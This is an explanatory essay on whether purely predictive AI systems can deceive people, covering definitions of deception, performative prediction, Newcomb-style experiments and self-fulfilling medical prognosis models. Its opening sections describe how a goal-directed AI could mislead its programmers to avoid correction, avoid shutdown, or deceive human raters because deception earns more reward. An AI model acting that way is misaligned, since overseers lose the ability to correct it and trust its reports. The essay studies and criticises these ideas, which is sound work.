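# Can a system that only predicts people deceive them?

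## The deception argument and the predictor that is supposed to escape it

A predictor is a system that takes in information and estimates what is true or what will happen, such as the chance of rain, the chance that a borrower defaults, or the next word of a text. Many predictors estimate what people will believe, say or do, and a system that does this well has knowledge that would also help a con artist. In AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, many researchers argue that this knowledge becomes dangerous when the system also has a goal. If a system has an accurate model of other agents and a goal that their beliefs can affect, then deception is useful to it. This claim is called the deception argument.

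A pure predictor looks like an exception to the deception argument. Its designers intend its outputs to depend only on what is likely to be true or to happen, not on the effects of those outputs. It has no goals, so causing a false belief would not advance any. Several proposals for safe AI, including Scientist AI, rest partly on the hope that such a predictor would not deceive people.

### The argument step by step

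1. The system has an accurate model of people. It can work out what they will believe after a given message, and what they will do once they believe it.
2. The system has a goal. It ranks possible outcomes and picks outputs that lead to the higher-ranked ones.
3. People's beliefs bear on the goal, because people act on their beliefs and their actions help or hinder.
4. The best outcome the system can reach while people believe the truth ranks below one that it can reach while they believe something false.
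5. The system therefore has a use for false beliefs, and its model of people contains the means of producing them.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. *Programmer deception*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives this step in nearly the same form and illustrates it with an example. Some programmers try to build a system that maximises happiness but accidentally build one that maximises pleasure. If they learn of the error, they will correct it, and there will be less pleasure in the future. The system's goal is therefore better served if the programmers keep believing that they built what they intended. The incentive to deceive them comes from that goal and the fact that they would interfere, even if nobody gave the system a preference for lying.

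*Instrumental Convergence*, in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nearly all goals have this property. A very capable system with almost any goal does better if people do not shut it down, so it has reason to avoid whatever might alarm them. Some goals are best served by a well-informed public, and some do not depend on anyone's beliefs, so the argument describes a tendency across goals and does not prove anything about each one. Making true belief part of the goal, an obvious repair, leaves step 2 unchanged. In Arbital's fanciful example, a system rewarded for programmers' true beliefs would do best by manufacturing vast numbers of tiny "programmers" who believe that lots of even numbers are even, and it would have to deceive the real programmers on the way there.

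Removing step 1 is no more promising, because a system that knew too little about people to mislead them would also know too little to explain anything to them. In *Deception by default*, Kornai examines deception that relies on what a speaker leaves out and a listener fills in, and concludes that it takes the same skills as effective communication.

The remaining premise is step 2, that the system has a goal. A pure predictor can satisfy step 1 as fully as any system, and step 3 may well be true of the world it operates in. But the predictor does not rank outcomes, so it has nothing to compare in step 4, and the conclusion no longer follows. This rules out one route by which a capable system comes to spread false beliefs, but there may be others. Some researchers also argue that training for accuracy can itself produce goals, which would restore step 2.

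### Two ways of defining deception

Whether a system without goals can deceive depends partly on how "deceive" is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* starts from the dictionary definition, which is to cause someone to believe what is false, and finds it too broad. Under that definition, a white object that looks red under a coloured lamp deceives people, and so does a woman who mentions a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, to a man who thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers therefore require intention, and use "mislead" for the wider category that includes accidents. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to believe something false, while knowing or believing that it is false.

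Two refinements matter for predictors. The philosopher Thomas Carson relaxes the last condition, requiring only that the deceiver not believe the thing is true. A man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but persuades a woman that it is, deceives her if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. The second refinement is that a deceiver need not say anything false. Suppose Pavel is going to Pinsk but wants Trofim to think he is going to Minsk. Pavel knows that Trofim distrusts him, so he truthfully says he is going to Pinsk. A system's accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that it doesn't deceive.

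Intention is awkward to apply to machines. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves it out of its working definition of deception because researchers have not settled whether, or how far, it is useful to ascribe intentions to language models. Biologists had the same difficulty earlier with animals. Some fireflies mimic the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond, and calling this deceptive requires no theory of the firefly's intentions. A functional definition of this sort is based on what a signal does and why it persists.

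Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, apply the biological idea to AI. They call a signal deceptive when the receiver's resulting action brings the sender an actual or potential gain, when that action is a reasonable response to what the receiver now believes, and when that belief is out of line with the sender's own. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a system produces false or unfounded content but gains nothing from it. Their definition doesn't require intention, but it does require belief, since the third condition compares the receiver's belief with the sender's. Reading the first condition strictly, so that only a system with a goal can gain anything, rules out deception by a pure predictor too easily. The firefly's "gain" is whatever made its behaviour spread, and training does something similar to a machine.

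Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, took that reading in 2023 when writing about systems that learn from human ratings. He counted a system as deceptive if it misleads its human supervisor instead of doing the task because misleading earns at least as much reward. He did not require intent. In his example, raters mark answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, while a deceptive answer gets 6.5 if nobody notices and 1 if somebody does. Deception then earns a higher average rating than honesty only if it succeeds more than about 91 per cent of the time. Training pushes the system towards deceit above that rate and towards honesty below it, whether or not anything in the system resembles a wish to deceive.

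### Three questions for any case

Between them the two kinds of definition yield three questions.

1. Does the audience end with a false belief?
2. Did training or search pick the output because of what it does to its audience or to the world? If so, the output is *selected for effect*.
3. Does the system itself represent the belief as false?

On Thursday, a weather forecaster and a salesman who rents out marquees each tell the organiser of a village fête that it will rain on Saturday, but Saturday is dry. The organiser held the same false belief in both cases, so the first question does not separate them, but the second does. The forecaster relied on the pressure charts and would have written the same thing whoever was listening. The salesman predicted rain because it helps him rent out marquees. If the organiser were likely to cancel at the first mention of rain, he would have promised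 sunshine and sold awnings instead. Keeping the weather fixed and varying the listener is a good general test, because only an output selected for its effect should change. The third question also separates the two, since the forecaster believed what she wrote, while the salesman may have seen the charts and known better. He may also never have looked, which puts him in the same position as the man with the bridge.

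The last two questions can have different answers. Suppose a television station keeps the forecasters who draw the most viewers, and those who sincerely overestimate storms draw more. After some years, every forecaster at the station overestimates storms and believes their own forecasts, but the station has selected those forecasts for their effect on viewers. A machine that learns from audience ratings is in much the same position as the forecasters who remain.

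Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives the opposite case, a false report that nothing selected. He imagines a device that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it. The record then looks like a cover-up, but the second toss did not depend on the first or on anyone who might read the result. For language models, Shkolnikov proposes comparing two situations. A model that has made the illicit trade protects its gains by denying it, while a model that has not made the trade gains nothing by confessing to it. If the model favours the false answer only when it gives the model an advantage, this is evidence that the advantage of misleading contributes to the preference. If it favours false answers in both situations, the cause is probably a more ordinary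 fault, like that of a model that repeats a popular misconception because its training text was full of it.

The first question has a clear answer only if it names a particular belief, because almost any statement leaves a listener with some mistaken idea, as a teacher's simplified account of the atom does. Probability forecasts complicate the question further. A dry Saturday does not prove wrong a forecaster who gave rain a 70 per cent chance, and the organiser who heard "70 per cent" as "certainly" supplied part of the error herself.

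The third question is the hardest to answer for language models, and some researchers think it is the one that matters. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with past attempts to teach apes language, reserves the word "deception" for an agent that misleads another while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. Showing this requires evidence about the inside of the system. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that such evidence is scarce because what a language model appears to believe shifts with the text it has just processed, far more than a person's or an animal's beliefs do, and because a model readily treats a description of a situation as a cue to play a part in it. For large models, then, often nobody will know the answer. The question is easier for a simple statistical formula, since a handful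 of coefficients contains no representation of what its readers believe.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Borrowers, drivers and voters, unlike the weather, respond to forecasts about them, so a prediction can affect people without any lying. A *performative prediction* is one whose publication or use changes the outcome it is about. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance carries out an act, as saying "I apologise" does. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys the machine learning research on the idea since 2020, with examples of both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions.

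A *self-fulfilling prediction* makes the outcome it predicts more likely. A bank's model rates a customer as high risk, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. A *self-defeating prediction* makes the outcome it predicts less likely. After a concert, a navigation app recommends a country lane as the fastest way home, half the audience takes it, and the lane jams. Some predictions are meant to be self-defeating. Some American school districts, for example, predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them in time.

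A *fixed point* is a prediction that matches the outcome it helps to produce. Suppose a bank predicts that 10 per cent of a group of customers will default, and this leads it to charge them a rate at which 14 per cent do. The prediction was wrong, partly because of the rate it led the bank to charge. If a prediction of 16 per cent leads to a rate at which 16 per cent default, then 16 per cent is a fixed point. Kehrenberg and colleagues apply the same idea to whole models, calling a model stable if it is still the best fit to the data after people have reacted to it. They note that there can be more than one stable model.

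A weather forecaster can become accurate only by tracking the weather more closely, but a pure predictor's forecast about a person who will respond to it can also come true by changing what that person does. A record of accuracy does not show which of the two happened.

### How well machines now predict people

Until recently, one could treat all this as a thought experiment because machines forecast human affairs badly. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, a team of professional forecasters led a team of the best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By the summer of 2026, the lead was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). This parity applies to the best bots as a team. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by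 about 12 points.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of forecasting accuracy. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions drawn from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate, which makes this weaker evidence than the Metaculus result.

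Forecasts of elections or car sales are only loosely about what people think. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested something closer to step 1 of the deception argument. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects and almost 120,000 participants. They then had GPT-4 simulate how people would answer after seeing each version of the experimental material. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. The predictions were accurate even for studies that had not appeared when the model's training data ended, so memorization does not explain the result. However, the model consistently overestimated the size of effects, and it was less accurate on a second set of very large studies. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University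 of Technology, cautioned that predicting people's responses is not the same as understanding people.

The deception argument requires only prediction. A campaign manager could run a thousand draft messages, some true and some false, through one of the models now much stronger than 2023's GPT-4, and send whichever one it predicts will shift the most votes. The model would only have made predictions, but the message voters received would still have been chosen for its effect on them, to serve the campaign manager's goal.

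## An experiment in which people were told an AI had predicted their choice

*AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Aoi Naito and Hirokazu Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 participants in all. Naito and Shirado registered their plans for each study before collecting the data. In three of the studies, participants were told that an AI had predicted their choice, but they didn't see the prediction before choosing. More than 40 per cent gave up a guaranteed dollar, and far fewer did so when a random wheel replaced the AI.

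### Newcomb's problem for a few dollars

The task comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A predictor examines you and then sets out two boxes. One visibly contains 1,000 dollars. The other is opaque, and contains a million dollars if the predictor expects you to take only that box, or nothing if it expects you to take both. You then take either the opaque box or both, and nothing you do at that point can change the contents.

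Naito and Shirado reduced the payoffs to amounts they could pay in an online study. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the predictor had indicated that the participant would open only Box B, and was empty if it had indicated that the participant would open both boxes.

The participant doesn't know whether Box B is full, but taking both boxes pays a dollar more either way. If Box B is full, taking both pays 4 dollars and taking Box B alone pays 3. If it is empty, taking both pays 1 dollar and taking Box B alone pays nothing.

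People who argue for taking one box treat the choice as evidence about what the predictor did. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice a person makes. People who take only Box B then average 3*p* dollars, and people who take both average 1 + 3(1 − *p*). Taking one box therefore pays more on average when *p* is above two-thirds. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that, with the usual stakes, anything above 50.05 per cent is enough. Evidential decision theory recommends the option that would be the best news about one's payoff, so it favours one box above these thresholds. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes, so it favours both boxes at any accuracy. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

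So someone who thinks the AI is right 80 per cent of the time can defend giving up the dollar on evidential grounds. No one can defend it under either theory when a random wheel filled the box, because the wheel's result has no connection with the choice.

### How many people gave up the dollar

Study 1 had 200 participants. Half faced the supposed AI and half faced the wheel. The AI appeared as a robot whose eyes followed the mouse cursor, and participants moved the cursor over it or clicked on it until a progress bar filled. In the AI group, 41 per cent took only Box B, compared with 26 per cent in the wheel group.

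Study 2, about ten months later, had 601 participants and varied what happened before people chose. Some first had an eight-exchange conversation with a chatbot, which asked about an expensive purchase, then about luck, risk and regret, and ended by saying that it now knew what they would do. Others read only that an AI would make a prediction. The conversation made no detectable difference, with 42 per cent taking one box after it and 45 per cent without it. Among people facing the random generator, the figure was 15.3 per cent, whether or not they had watched it make ten trial draws.

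Naito and Shirado pooled the two studies and found that the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI as with the wheel, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The separate results were rather different, about 2 times as high in Study 1 and a little over 4 in Study 2. Most of the difference between the studies comes from the wheel groups, because the AI groups behaved much alike in both.

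They also report that the AI reduced earnings by 10.7 to 42.9 per cent. Across the two studies, 42.9 per cent of the people facing an AI left a dollar behind, so the average loss across everyone facing an AI was about 43 cents. That is 10.7 per cent of the 4 dollars available if Box B is always full, and 42.9 per cent of the 1 dollar available if it is always empty. Both percentages compare the participants with people who always take both boxes. But about 18 per cent of the wheel groups also left the dollar, so the average loss attributable to the AI is nearer 25 cents.

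In Study 3, 303 people read three hypothetical stories with the same structure. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you would interview elsewhere, and a second company now invites you to an interview. The other stories concerned a free data coupon and a low-paid freelance task. Each participant had an AI predictor in one story, a human expert in another and no predictor in the third. The human experts had a larger effect than the AI. Participants earned the same whatever they answered, so this is weaker evidence than the box tasks, but it suggests that people will defer to any predictor they find credible, not only an AI.

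### Why they might have done it

Naito and Shirado attribute the effect to perceived predictive authority, meaning that people treat the AI as able to foresee their choice and reason accordingly. In Study 2, they asked each participant how often the predictor would match the choice they had just made in 100 new attempts. They then compared several models of how people might use that estimate to decide. A person who reasons causally values taking one box at a dollar less than taking two, whatever the estimate. For a person who reasons evidentially, the value of taking one box minus the value of taking two is 6*p* − 4 dollars, where *p* is the estimated probability of a match. This difference is −1 when *p* is one-half, zero when it is two-thirds, and +2 when it is 1.

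A model that mixed the two kinds of reasoning fitted the choices best. The weight on evidential reasoning was 68 per cent for people facing the AI and 44 per cent for people facing the random generator, but the uncertainty was large, with an 82.6 per cent probability that the weight was really higher for the AI group. Participants also gave their estimates after choosing, so anyone who had just given up a dollar had a motive to rate the AI highly. The studies are therefore much better evidence that the AI label changed choices than evidence of why it did.

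Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, offer an older explanation that doesn't involve authority. They argue that people who face an unknown often fail to work through each possibility in turn. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by competing whatever the other does, many of their subjects competed when they knew the other player's move, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't. They also gave 40 people a Newcomb problem with a fictitious computer program as the predictor, and 65 per cent took one box. The same failure could well explain why people in the random-wheel group gave up a dollar. It does less to explain the difference between that group and the AI group, because the contents of Box B were equally unknown to both.

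People seem to grant this kind of authority on very little evidence. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, had 238 people play a simulated investment game and then read invented predictions about their investing, supposedly from an AI, astrology and personality psychology. In the reference group, which received favourable predictions, participants rated the AI's predictions 5.1 out of 7 for validity on average. The astrological ones scored 0.66 points lower. Participants who believed the astrology more also tended to believe the AI more, and there was no evidence that analytical thinkers were harder to convince. Participants rated unfavourable predictions more than a point lower than favourable ones, which suggests that the ratings depended partly on whether people liked what they read.

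### A prediction that became more accurate without changing

In Study 4, 201 participants did the box task for five rounds. For 100 of them, the AI "predicted" one box every time, so Box B always held 3 dollars. For the other 101, it "predicted" two boxes every time, so Box B was always empty. Participants saw the result after each round. The share of predictions that matched people's choices rose from 50.7 per cent in the first round to 59.2 per cent in the fifth.

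The starting figure is what chance would give. If 40 per cent of people take one box, the prediction comes true for 40 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second, and the average is about half. Any other percentage gives the same average. The increase does need an explanation, and Naito and Shirado interpret it as the effect of a self-fulfilling prediction.

A simpler reading is that people who keep finding Box B empty learn to take both boxes. Someone who opens only an empty Box B earns nothing that round, and can get a dollar next time by opening Box A as well. Someone whose Box B is full earns 3 or 4 dollars and has no comparable reason to change. If so, the predictions' accuracy should rise only in the group with the empty box, whereas it should rise in both groups if trust in the AI were leading people to choose what it predicted.

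The results favour the simpler reading. In Naito and Shirado's statistical model, the odds of taking one box fell by about a quarter with each round in the empty-box group. In the full-box group the odds hardly changed, and chance could easily explain the small difference. Nearly all of the extra accuracy came from people who had stopped opening only the one box when it was empty.

The two-box prediction helped bring about its own outcome, because it emptied the box and the empty box changed people's choices. If everyone in that group had ended up taking both boxes, the prediction would have been a fixed point. But the missing money could have changed their choices even if the AI's authority had no effect. People would presumably have learned the same lesson if someone had forgotten to fill Box B five times in a row. Study 4 can't separate these explanations because it had no group that faced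 the same run of empty boxes but believed chance had produced them.

Repetition causes another problem, because one of Neal's conditions for a true Newcomb problem is that nobody has a reason to choose with later predictions in mind. A participant in Study 4 who suspected that the AI was learning from her could sensibly take one box early on, hoping for a full box later, and give up when the box stayed empty, which would produce the same decline. This also complicates Naito and Shirado's finding that the effect remained detectable even when predictions repeatedly failed, because some of the people who persisted may have been trying to train the predictor.

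### Who deceived the participants

No algorithm made predictions in these studies. In Studies 1 and 4, the "AI" was a fixed rule that gave the same answer for everyone in a group, and the robot's eyes did not affect that answer. The chatbot in Study 2 was a real language model, GPT-4.1, but the experimenters instructed it to make people feel understood and predicted. The effect on choices came from the participants' trust and the experimenters' framing.

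Participants who accepted the instructions falsely believed that an AI had assessed them and predicted their choice. Some may also have thought, falsely, that their choice could still affect the contents of Box B. Others may have used their estimate of the AI's accuracy to treat their choice as evidence of what the box contained, in which case that first belief was their only mistake.

The fixed prediction was not selected for its effect on that belief, and participants could not see it until they had chosen. It passes the test of varying the listener because it was the same for every participant, though it was also the same regardless of what was true. But Naito and Shirado did choose the framing, which included the robot, the progress bar and the chatbot's questions, for its effect on participants, and they used two other language models to refine the chatbot's instructions.

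A rule that always returns "one box" doesn't represent anyone's beliefs, so it couldn't have represented the participants' belief as false. GPT-4.1 might have represented its closing claim to know the participant's choice as a bluff, but the experiment didn't test this. The experimenters certainly knew the belief was false, so on the traditional definition they used the machine to deceive the participants. Psychologists often deceive participants with an ethics board's approval.

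### What would change if the predictor were accurate

If the AI had been a pure predictor that was right 90 per cent of the time at these stakes, people who took only Box B would have averaged 2.70 dollars and people who took both would have averaged 1.30. Trust in the AI would have gone with higher earnings, and people who believed it could foresee their choice would have been right. The losses that Naito and Shirado measured therefore do not measure the cost of trusting a predictor with real skill. Neal would still advise taking both boxes at 90 per cent, arguing that the money is already in place. He also points out that a predictor can reach a high average by sorting people into categories, such as philosophy students, so a person who is unusual for her category may have little reason to think the average applies to her.

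It is also uncertain how people would react to a skilful prediction when no money depends on it. For *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (2024), Gorny, Groos and Strobel trained a real model on roughly 15,700 past decisions in the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to share with another. The model used basic demographic information to predict whether a participant would give up to a quarter, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. Seeing the prediction did not significantly move people out of the predicted range, though they gave somewhat less within it. People who particularly resent threats to their freedom were more likely to depart from the range. This response is much weaker than in the box experiments, but the two designs differ in so many ways that the predictor's accuracy may explain little of the difference.

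Study 4 is the least informative of the four about accurate predictors, because its feedback was the opposite of what an accurate predictor would produce. If the predictor were usually right, people who took only Box B would mostly find 3 dollars in it, and people who took both boxes would mostly find Box B empty. After five such rounds, people might well learn to take only Box B and leave the dollar in the other box.

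## A medical prognosis model that stays accurate while it harms patients

Hospitals, unlike the experimenters in the box studies, use real prediction models, and people there can form false beliefs even when nobody means to mislead them. An outcome prediction model is a statistical model that estimates a patient's chance of some result, such as surviving for six months, from what doctors know about the patient. Doctors often use these estimates to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a model can lead doctors to worse decisions and still be good at telling apart patients who will live and patients who will die.

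### The radiotherapy example

The main example is hypothetical but rests on realistic medical assumptions. A medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to give it to fewer people. The centre decides to give it only to the patients who are likely to live longest, because it assumes the side effects are worth bearing for them.

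Researchers use the centre's records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Fast-growing tumours are more aggressive, so the model correctly gives patients who have them a lower chance of survival. The centre stops treating these patients and continues to treat those with slow-growing tumours.

In the example, radiotherapy helps patients with fast-growing tumours live longer but does not extend the lives of the others. The centre now treats only the patients who gain nothing from it. The patients it has stopped treating already had the worse outlook, and now they do even worse, which is consistent with the model's prediction that they would do poorly.

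Some real scoring systems can lead to the same policy. For example, doctors use the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, because they expect the treatment to be futile. They may well be right, but the score's accuracy doesn't show whether they are.

### What the accuracy figures show

*Discrimination* is a model's ability to give higher chances to people who turn out to have the outcome than to people who don't. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve). Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor was given a higher chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

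*Calibration* is how closely the forecast percentages match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, 40 per cent of the patients given a 40 per cent chance of survival survive. Halving all the model's percentages would preserve its discrimination, because the ranking would stay the same, but the model would no longer be well calibrated.

Suppose the centre has 100 patients with each type of tumour. Sixty of those with slow-growing tumours survive for six months, whether or not they have radiotherapy. Forty of those with fast-growing tumours survive that long with radiotherapy, and 20 without it. A model fitted to records from when everyone had radiotherapy forecasts a 60 per cent chance of surviving six months for the first group and 40 per cent for the second.

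| | Before the centre used the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours (forecast: 60%) | 100 treated, 60 survive | 100 treated, 60 survive |
| Fast-growing tumours (forecast: 40%) | 100 treated, 40 survive | None treated, 20 survive |
| All survivors | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Share of survivors who had the better forecast | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Share of those who died who had the worse forecast | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 120 (67%) |
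| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With only two possible forecasts, the AUC is the average of the two percentages above it. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71 even though twenty more people die. A committee that checked only discrimination would conclude that the model works better in use than it did on the old records.

Calibration does suffer, because the model still forecasts 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 per cent now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, and many experts recommend updating a model on newer data when its performance slips. Here, the updated model would forecast 20 per cent survival for these patients and 60 per cent for the others. The centre would go on treating the same patients and the same numbers would survive, so the new forecasts are a fixed point. They are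 well calibrated and discriminate better than the originals did, but the 20 extra deaths continue.

### When harm raises the score

The mathematical result concerns a deliberately simple setting with one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no characteristic, such as fast or slow growth. Before they have the model, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose forecast is above a threshold, which separates patients who have the characteristic from those who don't. The mix of patients stays the same.

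Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if doctors treat the patients with the better forecasts, and the treatment never reduces anyone's chance of a good outcome, the AUC cannot fall after deployment, however well the model discriminated at first. Whether the change harms patients depends on whom the centre treated before. If it treated no one, the patients with the better outlook gain a treatment and nobody loses one. If it treated everyone, the patients with the worse outlook lose a treatment that may have been helping them. The gap between the groups widens in both cases, so the AUC rises.

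The simulations also covered a range of treatment effects, including some where the treatment helped one group and hurt the other. They produced harmful models with a rising AUC without extreme assumptions, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

A model can also become less accurate while it helps patients. Suppose the centre had treated no one, and then used a model to find the patients with the worst outlook and give them radiotherapy. The two columns of results in the table would swap places, so twenty more people would survive and the AUC would fall from 0.71 to 0.60. A hospital that withdrew the model because its AUC had fallen might be withdrawing one that was saving lives. Medical predictions are often meant to prompt treatment that stops them from coming true. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) gives the example of a woman who learns that she has a gene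 mutation linked to breast cancer and has her breast tissue removed, so that the predicted cancer cannot develop there.

### Why good calibration before and after can mean that nothing changed

The second result concerns a model that is well calibrated both on the old records and after doctors start using it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such a model has made no difference to the outcome it predicts. For each group of patients,

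change in survival rate = change in the share treated × effect of the treatment on survival.

For patients with fast-growing tumours, the share treated goes from 1 to 0 and the treatment adds 0.20 to the survival rate, so their survival rate changes by −1 × 0.20 = −0.20. If the forecast is well calibrated both on the old records and afterwards, it equals both the old survival rate and the new one. The two rates must be the same, so either doctors treat the group as they did before or the treatment has no effect on its survival.

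The proof assumes that the mix of patients stays the same, that the model gives the two groups different forecasts, and that the model affects outcomes only through the choice of treatment. It therefore leaves out any effect that hearing the forecast might have on a patient.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model like this is useless for deciding on treatment, which is slightly too strong. If radiotherapy did nothing for patients with fast-growing tumours, withholding it would leave their survival unchanged and the model well calibrated, and it would spare them the side effects, which was the centre's purpose. The result shows that the model is useless for improving the outcome it predicts, but it may still be useful for avoiding other harms. Good calibration also doesn't distinguish a harmless policy from an entrenched bad one, because the updated model in the radiotherapy example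 is well calibrated on the data from both before and after its introduction.

### The false belief

A doctor at the centre sees a patient with a fast-growing tumour and reads that she will probably die within six months. This is true, since 80 per cent of patients like her die now that the centre doesn't treat them, up from 60 per cent when it did.

The doctor then wrongly infers that radiotherapy would not help her. It would double her chance of surviving, from 20 to 40 per cent. To see this, he would have to compare her chances with and without treatment, and the model gives him only one number. *From algorithms to action*, by van Amsterdam and other co-authors, explains that such a model estimates the chance of the outcome if doctors go on making the same treatment decisions as they always have. Doctors at this centre had always treated everyone, so 40 per cent is her chance with radiotherapy,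 yet the doctor uses it as a reason to withhold radiotherapy. Even a better model could not have learned her chance without treatment from the old records, since they contained no untreated patients.

In the new records, patients with poor forecasts die at an even higher rate than the model predicted, so a doctor who thought they were beyond help will see little reason to reconsider. The patients he still treats do fairly well, so radiotherapy seems to be helping them, even though they would have done just as well without it.

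### How a true prediction can be at fault

*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) argues that a prediction can be flawed even if it comes true. Most self-fulfilling predictions, it argues, begin with a "process mistake", which is to treat something as independent of your own activity when your activity affects it. The medical centre treats survival as a fact about tumours, although survival also depends on the centre's treatment policy. When the prediction comes true, nobody gets the surprise that would normally lead them to look for a mistake.

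They illustrate this with two police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high. A software bug has made the forecasts essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places, where they record more crime because there are more of them to notice it. The other rotates her officers through those places without increasing their number. After a month, she finds that the forecasts were useless and complains. The first captain concludes that they were largely right and trusts them more. Both checked the predictions against the results, which is normally the responsible thing to do.

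The problem is most severe for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. When tests suggest that a patient will not recover, doctors and family often decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) points out that a wrong prediction of a poor outcome then looks exactly like a right one. Doctors do discover a wrong prediction of a good outcome, because they continue treatment and the patient fails to recover. The hidden errors can also affect new tests. If researchers judge a new test by whether patients died, and some died because an older test was wrong, they will count the new test as correct when it makes the same mistake. The straightforward way to find these errors is to keep treating patients whose outlook seems hopeless, but this might leave some of them in a condition that they and their families wanted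 to avoid.

*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) tried to estimate how many such patients might have recovered. Thirty-eight experts reviewed the cases of 1,431 people who had died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. In 913 cases, at least one expert thought the patient would have had at least a 1 per cent chance of waking and leaving hospital alive with continued support. All the experts who reviewed the case agreed in only 227 of these, and in 18 they all put the chance at 10 per cent or more. The median estimate was below 1 per cent.

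So most of these predictions were probably right, though some patients may have lost a real chance of recovery. The experts' estimates are not an independent check either, because the experts learned what to expect by seeing patients in hospitals that withdraw life support.

### Testing whether a forecast changes the outcome

A more direct test is to assign forecasts at random. In ordinary use, patients with poor forecasts differ in other ways from patients with good ones, so a difference in survival doesn't show that the forecast had any effect. Random assignment removes those other differences. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, turn this into a procedure to use before deploying a model. They assign each case one of two predictions by the equivalent of a coin toss, record the outcomes, and run a standard statistical test on the difference between the groups.

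They also estimate how many cases the test needs. If *s* is the sum of the two groups' survival rates and *d* is the difference between them, the number in each group is about

*n* = 3.84 × (2*s* − *s*²) / (2*d*²).

If the medical centre did this with all its patients, and its doctors gave radiotherapy only after a good forecast, survival would be 50 per cent in the group with good forecasts and 40 per cent in the other. In that case *n* is about 190. If the survival rates were 50 and 49 per cent, *n* would be about 19,000. Both figures are too low for a reliable test, because an average result at these sizes only just reaches statistical significance, so about half of such tests would miss a real effect.

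The basic test compares averages across all patients. If a forecast helped one group of patients and hurt another, the effects could cancel out, so a negative result does not show that the forecast is harmless. Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on simulated effects and on data from an online fashion shop. In the shop data, the "prediction" was a recommended item's position on the page, and the outcome was whether the customer clicked on it. They found a very small effect in the men's data and none in the women's. With samples of 100,000, the test detected the men's effect only about half the time.

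They have not tried it on patients, and it is hard to see how a hospital could do so with a treatment that matters. The hospital would have to give doctors invented prognoses for dying people, deceiving the doctors to find out whether honest forecasts mislead them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives some randomly chosen doctors access to the model and compares their patients' survival with that of the other doctors' patients. This shows whether using the model does good or harm without anyone having to invent a forecast.

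### Does the model deceive the doctors?

The doctors at the centre end up falsely believing that radiotherapy would be wasted on patients with fast-growing tumours. The model turns one fact about a tumour into one of two percentages. It doesn't represent the effect of radiotherapy or what a doctor thinks, so it doesn't represent the doctors' belief as false.

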